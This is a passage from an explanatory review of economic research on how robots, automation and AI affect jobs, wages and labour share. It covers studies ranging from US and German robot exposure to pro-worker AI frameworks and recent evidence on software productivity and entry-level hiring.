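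Each robot reduced employment by about six jobs in the commuting zone that got it. The national loss was smaller because people everywhere bought the cheaper goods and shared in the profits. A comparison between zones cannot measure those gains, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated them with a model. They concluded that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. American firms had added roughly one robot per thousand workers by 2007, so robots alone explain very little of the long stagnation in pay. Most of any effect of automation would have to come from software and single-purpose machines, which the robot count leaves out.

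These estimates could be wrong for several reasons. The robot figures come from surveys of robot makers, cover only 19 broad industries and don't show what each machine can do. Carmakers own 38% of the robots, so the study might be measuring the decline of Detroit's car industry. The industries that bought robots might also have been in trouble everywhere, perhaps because of Chinese competition, and bought the robots in response.

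Acemoglu and Restrepo have fairly good answers to the last two objections. Dropping the 1% of zones with the highest exposure, which include Detroit, makes the estimated job loss larger. Output grew in the industries that adopted robots fastest, which makes collapsing demand an unlikely explanation, and controlling for Chinese imports makes no difference. Places that later had high exposure showed no unusual trend in jobs or pay between 1970 and 1990. However, the estimated effect on employment is about 30% smaller without a control for light manufacturing, which was shrinking for other reasons.

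### Robots in other rich countries

In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other causes of growth, they used the fact that some industries involve more of the reaching and handling that robots do well. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, raised total factor productivity and lowered prices. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of employment shrank.

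The effect of robots on the labour share is unclear. Restrepo calculates from Graetz and Michaels's estimates that moving from no robots to the level in carmaking raised output per worker by 66 to 100 log points and pay by only 10, which implies that labour's share fell by roughly 43% to 59%. Yet Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, reported no significant effect on the labour share in an earlier version of their study. A fall of that size should have been easy to detect, so Restrepo's estimate is probably too large.

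Germany has the most detailed data. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) uses daily employment records for every German employee except civil servants, across 402 counties, and much the same method as Acemoglu and Restrepo. An early version, *German Robots*, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, close to the American figure of two to three in exposed areas. But in Germany, new jobs in services fully offset the loss, as *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) reports.

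Most German factory workers were not dismissed when robots arrived. Their employers moved them to new tasks in the same plant, which Dauth and colleagues judge to be better jobs by several measures, and hired fewer young people. The harm therefore fell mainly on people just starting work, although in the 2017 version of the study, existing workers' greater job security came with lower wages. Machine operators with mid-level qualifications lost most, and managers gained. Robots raised labour productivity but not average pay, so they contributed to a fall in the labour share.

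### Why firms that automate often grow

Studies of individual firms seem to give the most positive results. Restrepo's review includes these estimates of how manufacturers that adopted robots fared compared with similar firms that did not.

| Country | Sales or value added | Employment | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | +20% | +10% | −4.3 points |
| Spain | +25% | +10% | −6.5 points |
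| Denmark | +20% | +10% | −10% |

Estimates for the Netherlands are similar. In Denmark, where the records show what each employee does, production workers' share of the wage bill fell by 20% within five years.

Jobs can grow at the firms that automate while the industry loses them. Suppose four firms each employ 100 people to make 100 chairs a week. One buys robots, cuts its price and sells 120 chairs a week, which it makes with 110 workers. Customers now buy 404 chairs in total instead of 400, so the other three firms sell 284 and need 284 workers. The first firm has added 10 jobs and its rivals have cut 16. A researcher comparing firms would see employment grow by 10% at the one with robots and shrink by about 5% at the others, while the industry has gone from 400 workers to 394.

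This is called business stealing, and economists found it among French and Spanish manufacturers. It need not reduce total employment. If the lower price had raised total sales above 410 chairs, the industry would have gained jobs. A comparison between firms cannot show whether the industry gained or lost jobs. It may also exaggerate the effect of robots on a firm, because firms that are already growing quickly are more likely to buy them.

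Two other studies found no sign of displacement. In Finland, manufacturers that received subsidies for new equipment increased their sales and employment, but their labour share and mix of workers did not change. In France, Philippe Aghion and co-authors studied imported automation equipment and found that employment rose across whole industries as well as at the firms that bought it. Firms taking sales from French competitors can't explain the industry-wide increase, although French exporters may have taken sales from foreign rivals.

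Restrepo argues that these investments were mostly not automation in the task model's sense, because the Finnish firms bought machines to make new products and the French firms were often buying more of the kinds of equipment they already had. On his account, machines took over little new work in either country. Aghion's team thinks that the machines did replace people, but that the extra sales created more jobs than were lost. Restrepo's reading is plausible for Finland, where the researchers knew what the machines were for, but less convincing for France. If economists decide that an investment was not automation because nobody lost work, they can no longer use such cases to test whether automation displaces people.

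### What happens to the workers themselves

A firm can grow while its existing workers do badly. Dutch researchers studied firms that suddenly spent heavily on outside automation specialists in a year between 2000 and 2016. Over the next five years, people who already worked there were more likely to leave, and lost a total of about 10% of one year's income compared with similar workers elsewhere.

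In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied a much wider range of inventions by comparing the text of American patents with job descriptions. They took the most original and influential tenth of patents and used GPT-4, a language model, to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine. They treated a patent that closely matched an occupation's routine tasks as labour-saving, and one that matched its non-routine tasks as complementary, meaning it should make workers more productive. For example, Amazon's patent on one-click buying most closely matched the routine work of order clerks. The researchers then used tax records to follow the earnings of people in each occupation, including years without work.

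Labour-saving inventions lowered earnings in every group of workers studied, with or without degrees and inside or outside manufacturing. In an earlier version of the study, which Restrepo cites, workers whose exposure to these inventions was one standard deviation higher earned 2.3% less after ten years. Between half and two-thirds of the effect came from a higher risk of losing a job and doing badly afterwards.

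Complementary inventions increased employment and total pay in the occupations they affected, but the people already in those occupations earned slightly less on average. Older workers and the highest earners in each occupation lost the most. Kogan and colleagues think this is because new technology makes some experience obsolete. An accountant who has spent twenty years mastering one system loses that advantage when the firm replaces it, even if the new system leads the firm to hire more accountants.

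Workers also gain when their industry becomes more productive, and in one of the estimates this offsets much of the earnings loss from labour-saving inventions. On the same scale, a worker's own exposure to these inventions lowers earnings by 3.0%, while the industry's exposure to inventions of both kinds raises them by 2.5%.

A patent doesn't show that a particular employer used the invention. The economists also assumed, when sorting the inventions, that technology replaces people in routine tasks and helps them in other tasks, which is part of what they want to show. But employment fell in occupations exposed to inventions classed as replacing people and rose in those exposed to inventions classed as helping them, so the distinction does seem to reflect a real difference.

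American cities replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching at different times between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators quickly fell by 50% to 80%. Women who had already been operators were later 8 percentage points less likely to have a job, and many of those who did work had moved to lower-paid occupations. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to work as before, though some may have earned less. In Germany, by contrast, robots hurt young workers most. One likely reason is that German car plants had other work for their existing staff, while automated telephone exchanges had little.

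### Where the disagreements come from

These studies conflict largely because they measure different things. The Dutch results show this most clearly. Firms that adopted robots added jobs, while existing employees at firms that automated lost income. The French and American robot results can also both be right, because the French study compares firms with their competitors and the American one compares whole towns.

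This cannot explain the difference between Germany and the United States, since both studies compare local areas and both found similar losses in manufacturing. The countries differed in whether other local employers hired more people. Restrepo suggests that Germany gained more from robots in the same places that lost factory jobs, perhaps because the companies that build and install robots were nearby. Stronger unions and worker representation may also have encouraged German firms to retrain people. With only two countries to compare, nobody can say how much each of these mattered.

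The type of machine also matters, even within one country. Computer-controlled machine tools spread through American metalworking before robots did. Leah Boustan and co-authors found that between 1970 and 2000 these tools reduced metalworking jobs in the areas most exposed to them, but other local manufacturers hired enough people to keep total factory employment steady. American towns did lose factory jobs overall when robots followed.

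Some disagreements are about what to count as automation. Two teams used patents to study how automation affected employment in American local labour markets. One counted any device that works on its own, which included 90% of patents in computing and communications, and found that automation increased employment. The other counted only inventions that could take over tasks people were doing, and found that automation reduced employment.

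## What kind of AI would make workers' skills more valuable?

Past technologies lowered some workers' pay by taking over their tasks and raised others' by giving them new ones. If AI follows the same pattern, its effect on pay will depend partly on what firms build it to do. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe which uses of AI they think would help workers. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they say many useful inventions don't meet this definition.

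### Needed and scarce

Acemoglu and colleagues use "skills" for broad abilities, such as reasoning or dexterity, and "expertise" for know-how tied to particular tasks, such as welding or translating. Expertise earns a good wage only if employers need it and few people have it. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both direct traffic to keep people safe, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Guards train for one to three days, while controllers need two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A school that runs short of guards can train a parent or a controller to do the job, but an airport that runs short of controllers can't use crossing guards.

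A technology can therefore lower pay by ending the need for some expertise or by making it common. It can also create a need that few people can yet meet, as large digital datasets did for data scientists. That job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 it covered 246,000 Americans with median pay of $113,000. (Minimum wages, bargaining and social norms affect pay too, as the three economists acknowledge, but they set these aside.)

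### Five types of technology

The framework has five types of technology, and most real inventions combine several. All five usually raise output per hour. The table shows their other effects on the workers directly affected.

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Wages | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Up or down | Little change |
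| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Often down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Same split | Unclear |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics, ethernet | Up | Up | Up |

Labour-augmenting technology makes people better at work they already do. An electrician with a powered cable stripper finishes more installations, but doesn't necessarily earn more. Suppose output per hour rises by 25%. If competition then lowers the price of an installation by 10%, an hour's work brings in 12.5% more, but if the price falls by 30%, an hour's work brings in 12.5% less. The result depends on how many more installations customers buy when the price falls.

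Capital-augmenting technology improves a machine that people already use. Introducing the first cable stripper does not move tasks between people and machines, and neither does improving it, so labour's share of income barely changes.

Automating technology moves tasks from workers to machines. If a robot installs the cable, electricians lose that work even if customers buy far more cabling. Their knowledge of how to install it also loses its value, unless the task was so simple that there was little to know. As in the task model, labour's share of the industry's income falls. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened to make storytelling cheap.

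Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert people do work that used to require more expertise. For example, a medical technician can measure a patient's blood oxygen by clipping a pulse oximeter to a finger. Before, one person had to draw blood, another had to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. The technician becomes more valuable, while the others' expertise becomes less scarce unless they can move on to harder cases.

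New task-creating technology gives people work nobody did before. Electricians, for example, had to learn new ways of planning and maintaining buildings to work with Ethernet, fibre optics and heating systems that sense when a room is occupied. Demand for labour grows, and because the work is new, few people have the skills at first and nobody is already doing it who could be undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore say that this type alone "creates only winners" and is unambiguously pro-worker.

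That goes too far. In the podcast interview *Daron Acemoglu on Artificial Intelligence* (Social Science Bites, 2024), Acemoglu cites railways as a technology that created tasks, including for conductors, mechanics and engineers. He adds that even such technologies may displace some people. Railways displaced stagecoach drivers, for example. New work can also be badly paid. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but nearly anyone could learn to do them. Acemoglu and colleagues count these jobs as closer to "more work" than "new work". Their claim is therefore partly true by definition, because it excludes new tasks that don't need scarce expertise.

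ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), a polemic from a Washington think tank, rejects the whole approach. It argues that living standards rose largely because people did old tasks with less labour, as farmers did with tractors, and that most displaced workers find other jobs. In the latest official survey, about 66% of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, and most of those back in full-time work earned as much as before or more. But about a third weren't working, and the survey covers people who lost work for any economic reason, so it can't show how those displaced by machines fared. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society.

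### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the framework with three imaginary AI tools. About 161,000 Americans maintain aircraft and their electronics, and their median pay was $79,000 in 2024. These workers need vocational training and either a federal certificate or supervision by somebody who has one.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors mounted on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying mechanics $79,000 for knowledge the machine supplies, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The people who took these jobs might still gain if their other options paid less.

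The AMT Assistant is an AI tool for trained aircraft mechanics. A mechanic uploads photographs, test data and notes, and the tool suggests which tests to run, fills in the paperwork and forecasts when the plane can fly. It also generates practice repair cases. With this help, mechanics can take on rare and complex faults they could not have handled before. But novices can also do work that employers used to reserve for senior staff, so the Assistant is partly an expertise-levelling tool, and experienced mechanics could end up worse off.

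AMT Liftoff, an AI tool, teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them once they start. Acemoglu and colleagues call it unequivocally pro-worker because it extends mechanics' expertise without making anyone else's less valuable. That judgment depends on their assumption that there are almost no spacecraft mechanics yet, and they accept that such cases may be rare. The new work also comes from the growth of spaceflight, and the AI only helps people reach it sooner. Once the field fills up, a tool that trains newcomers quickly will hold down the pay of those already there.

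### A tool already in use

Schneider Electric, a large electrical company, has built a real tool much like the Assistant. A technician sends it pictures and details of faulty equipment. A language model compares them with a database of earlier problems, most of them documented by experienced electricians, and suggests what to try next. The model also drafts maintenance reports, which engineers with graduate degrees used to write from sensor data and help requests. The engineers still check and correct the drafts, but finishing a report reportedly takes half as long as before.

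Acemoglu and colleagues expect Schneider's tool to raise demand for electricians and engineers, but they have no data on wages. Their only figure is that it halves the time needed for a report, which shows that it saves labour. Of an AI search tool for American patent examiners, they say that merely speeding up existing work may not make expertise more valuable. By that standard, whether Schneider's tool makes expertise more valuable depends on whether people use it to do harder jobs. The economists say it allows this but don't measure it.

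The best-measured example from Acemoglu and colleagues is much simpler. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech, so that drivers with hearing impairments could talk to customers. These drivers had been getting more bad reviews than others with similar experience, but afterwards the gap closed and they went on to do better than other drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues count the chatbot as pro-worker because it made these drivers' other abilities more useful. It could equally be classed as an expertise-levelling tool, since it lets one group do something that other drivers already did, which shows how hard the five types are to apply.

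### Who got the new work?

In this framework, new tasks are the main hope for workers, and there is good evidence that they matter. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) found in *New Frontiers* that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in job specialities that did not exist in 1940. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles to see when new titles appeared, then linked the titles to census data on workers. The public census files are not detailed enough to identify the individuals who do new work, so the economists had to estimate how many there were.

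A new job title does not always mean a new job. Autor and Thompson (2026) note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that American statistical agencies did not recognise sommeliers before 2010, though restaurants had employed them for much longer. The six-in-ten figure is therefore best treated as approximate.

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They classified a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, and as augmentation if it resembled the goods or services an occupation produced, because it might then improve what those workers could offer. New job titles followed augmentation patents but not automation patents. New titles also appeared faster where population change raised demand for an occupation's output, and more slowly where Chinese imports reduced it.

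Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, such as operating numerically controlled machine tools or typing from a Dictaphone. Since 1980, it has been mostly in well-paid professional, technical and managerial jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Most of the factory and office workers who lost tasks to machines lacked the education that the well-paid jobs required.

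Automation patents also reduced demand for affected occupations more after 1980 than before, while the boost from augmentation did not grow. Autor and colleagues tentatively suggest that automation may be outpacing augmentation. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from industries' labour shares, which are quite different data from job titles and patents, so the agreement makes the conclusion somewhat more credible.

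### Expert tasks and simple tasks

Automation does not always lower pay in the occupations it affects. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. The table shows hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
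| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic arithmetic and filing, and left them with problems that required training to solve. It also took over inventory clerks' hardest tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, which left them mainly counting and shelving.

In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker must be able to do all of a job's tasks that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Automating that task lets more people compete for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Automating simple tasks leaves a more specialised job that fewer people can do, and pay rises.

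They tested this on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, using official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. To identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new, they used software that compares the meanings of sentences. They counted a task as expert if its description used rare words from a particular field, such as plumbing or engineering. Occupations that score one standard deviation higher on this measure of expertise pay 16% to 31% more, even after adjusting for education.

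When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18% and its employment fell relative to other occupations. The reverse happened when required expertise fell. Apart from these changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank, as in the standard task model.

Online shopping must explain some of the growth in inventory jobs, but higher demand alone would have raised pay as well. The fall in accounting jobs is more ambiguous because, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge, employers may have needed fewer clerks once each could do more. Averages for an occupation also can't show what happened to its original workers. If the least expert clerks left, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. Kogan and colleagues followed individuals and found that existing workers could lose out even when technology increased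 total pay in their occupation.

Autor and Thompson expect the same AI tool to have opposite effects on senior and junior programmers. Senior engineers, for whom writing routine code is a chore, can spend the time saved on design. But employers pay junior programmers mainly to write that code, so Autor and Thompson expect starting pay to fall and people with less technical training to find it easier to enter the field.

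### Does unreliability protect experts?

Modern AI learns from examples, so unlike conventional software it can take on tasks whose rules nobody can write down. Autor and Thompson consider this what really sets it apart from earlier machines. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that AI can advise people in work that depends on judgement, where older software was little help.

Advising an expert is different from replacing one, but an AI that can advise a doctor on a diagnosis may also be able to make the diagnosis. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that in most expert work AI will succeed more often as an adviser than as a replacement, because it makes mistakes. An AI that replaces an expert has to be right almost every time, while one that advises an expert can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. They also believe that AI able to outperform people at everything is a long way off.

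Software engineering already fits this argument badly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of that work with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

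These systems make mistakes too, and how much work they save depends on how long it takes to find those mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 one-hour jobs right. If an automatic test picks out the ten failures, people need only ten hours to redo them. If an expert has to spend 45 minutes checking each job, checking and redoing take 85 hours, and the firm saves little. Rewriting a program is close to the first case, because engineers can compare the new version with the old one. A treatment plan or a lesson is much harder to check.

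AI's unreliability protects experts mainly where errors are hard to detect, and this protection may not last. Driving is a high-stakes task, yet Acemoglu and colleagues note that driverless taxis are spreading across American cities. In chess and Go, teams of people and machines briefly beat either alone, until the machines improved and human help was no longer useful.

Workers and AI also have to work well together. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which some combinations of people and AI did worse than one or the other alone. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, suggests that tools should sometimes ask for a user's own hypothesis before showing the AI's answer, so that users don't follow it blindly.

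### When automating one job opens another

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI built to imitate people makes them easier to replace and so weakens their bargaining power, while AI that extends their abilities lets them insist on a share of the gains. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, think this distinction is misleading because automating a rare skill hurts the few people who have it but can open better jobs to everyone who can do the rest of the work.

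In their model a job consists of two tasks, and

output = min(task 1, task 2)

so doing more of one task is useless without more of the other. For a taxi driver, task 1 might be finding the way, which took London cabbies three or four years to learn, and task 2 driving, which most adults can do.

Suppose 10 specialists each produce and earn $100 a day, while 20 other people earn $60 a day elsewhere. An AI then takes over task 1 throughout the industry. Splitting the job between the AI and a person loses some efficiency, but each person can now spend the whole day on task 2 and produce $120, of which $36 pays for the AI. If competition passes the rest on to workers, all 30 people earn $84 a day. Each specialist loses $16 a day, each of the others gains $24, and total daily pay rises from $2,200 to $2,520.

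If everyone had been a specialist, as in an earlier model by Acemoglu, switching to the AI would only have lowered pay. The newcomers' gain also depends on the AI's price. If the AI cost $60 a day instead of $36, they would earn no more than before. Agrawal and colleagues accept that AI's owners may have enough market power to keep the gains.

Ride-hailing is a real example. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the United States had about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, while drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Drivers' combined earnings therefore more than doubled relative to the average wage, though some of the new drivers must have given up other paid work.

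Acemoglu and colleagues agree that the newcomers benefited and far outnumber the old drivers. They still don't call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it made knowledge of the streets worthless and lowered drivers' pay. Drivers now depend on being able to drive, which most adults can do, and driverless cars may soon do that too.

This reply defends the definition but doesn't show that workers as a whole lost. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans argues that it is contradictory to want a technology to expand what people can do and also raise the value of expertise, because expertise is valuable when it is scarce. Schools ended the advantage of the few who could read and write by teaching everyone else, but few people consider universal education bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues, though, call expertise-levelling technology ambiguous, not harmful, and they want licensing rules to let nurses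 with better tools do some of doctors' work.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that computers and the internet gave people new abilities, yet helped the well educated most. The evidence on new work since 1980 supports this. Whether a technology narrows pay gaps seems to depend at least as much on whose expertise it affects as on which of the five types it is.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate AI's effects using a model of the American labour market, based on the careers of people whom a survey has followed since 1979. In the model, AI can speed up tasks, automate them or simplify them so that they need less skill. With moderate AI progress, the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%. Simplification causes most of the fall in inequality, while automation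 and faster work cause most of the rise in average wages. Skills become less valuable, verbal skills most of all, so AI in this model does not meet the pro-worker definition, even though it helps the least skilled workers most.

The model leaves out new tasks, and its predicted gain in average wages is sensitive to the cost of adopting AI. Low-skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when Althoff and Reichardt include that cost, average wages rise by only 0.3%, though the wage ratio still falls by 15%. In the model, people also build skills by doing tasks that are difficult for them, so they learn less over their careers when AI makes those tasks easier.

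## What has AI done to output, pay and hiring so far?

By late 2026, economists had good evidence that AI speeds up many individual tasks. There was also evidence that employers were hiring fewer young people because of AI, but economists disputed it. They had found almost no effect on pay. American output per hour was growing at a healthy rate and workers' share of income had fallen to record lows, but nobody had shown that AI caused either.

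### Faster work on single tasks

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the first large field studies of AI at work, followed more than 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During each customer chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use or ignore. The staged introduction let the economists compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced and least skilled solved about 30% more. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work slipped slightly. The assistant had learned from past chats, so it could pass on good agents' methods to beginners.

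Software developers have since become the most closely studied group. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers given an early tool that suggests the next piece of code completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. In the same period, controlled experiments found speed-ups of 21% to 56% on isolated tasks, while a field study of experienced open-source developers found that AI slowed them by 19%. Most of these results come from tools that developers now consider primitive.

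### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and nearly 200,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

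The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this gives people a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

It is harder to say how much of the doubling came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. But developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so some of the heaviest users may have been productive for other reasons. Two stricter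 methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. Those methods probably underestimate the effect, because they count any effect AI had on the whole company at once as part of the general trend.

The company was also unusually well suited to AI. It put no limit on spending, and the average developer's monthly bill for the main AI tool rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was too small to distinguish from zero.

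The extra code doubled reviewers' workload. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also commented on far fewer pull requests and approved more without saying anything. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not obviously fall, but software problems can take years to appear.

### From code to finished software

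A pull request is only a step toward the software a company sells. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage from pull requests to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

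| Measure of output | With AI, as a multiple of output without it |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A developer might adopt AI at the start of a busy project, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI and by checking that adopters' output was not already rising faster. Their estimate for autocomplete also agrees fairly well with the randomised trials.

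The gains shrink because people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. Somebody has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this later human work is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, this gives

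output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

where code and human work both start at 1. If AI raises code to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. With unlimited code, output would rise by 26%, so by this point better code-writing tools are nearly useless. But if AI also made the human stage 50% more productive, output would rise by 80%. The small gain in releases is therefore a poor guide to the future if AI takes over more of the checking, as it had begun to do at the company that He and colleagues studied.

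Customers are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, sharply on Apple's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps find almost no users. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where AI may have been more valuable.

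The evidence on which programmers gain most is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, gains were similar for engineers at every level of seniority. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for less active developers. IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, a summary of a study in *Science* by Frank Neffke and co-authors, reports that gains were concentrated among experienced developers. A support agent can quickly tell whether a suggested reply makes sense, but finding the errors in a page of code takes skill. The customer-support study therefore doesn't show that AI generally helps beginners most.

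### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

If AI does the simple work that employers used to give beginners, the first sign might be fewer jobs for beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and runs to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work a language model could do, and tracked employment by age.

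Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11%. In the other three-fifths it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, when there would have been 110 if these jobs had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall is 19%. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. (The first version of the study reported 13% for that month, after adjusting for changes at each firm, so the two headline figures are not comparable.)

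Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages rose about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass job losses. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they already employed. German carmakers did something similar when they adopted robots.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly use AI to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell in the first group. In the second, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The task model predicts this pattern, which a general slump in office hiring would not explain as easily.

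According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment.

### Other explanations for the hiring gap

The most popular alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in hiring is higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies that had borrowed to grow stopped hiring. A hiring freeze hurts young people most because many of them don't have a job yet. If the occupations exposed to AI happened to be in industries that depend on cheap borrowing, a freeze could therefore produce what the payroll data show, which is fewer hires, few dismissals and no change for older workers.

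Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in occupations exposed to AI. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. These are good answers. If interest rates had caused the gap, one would expect it to stop growing at some point, even if the hiring freeze outlasted the high rates.

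A more serious problem is that employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, when many firms hired heavily for office and remote work. Some of the later fall in exposed occupations could be a correction to that hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that by November 2022 these occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic level relative to other occupations, so the later decline took them below it. That makes a simple correction unlikely, though firms that hired too many people may also cut too many.

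Controlling for how much education each occupation requires also shrinks the gap. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, and graduates may have been struggling for other reasons. Demand for them had been growing slowly since about 2000, well before language models. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't separate these possibilities.

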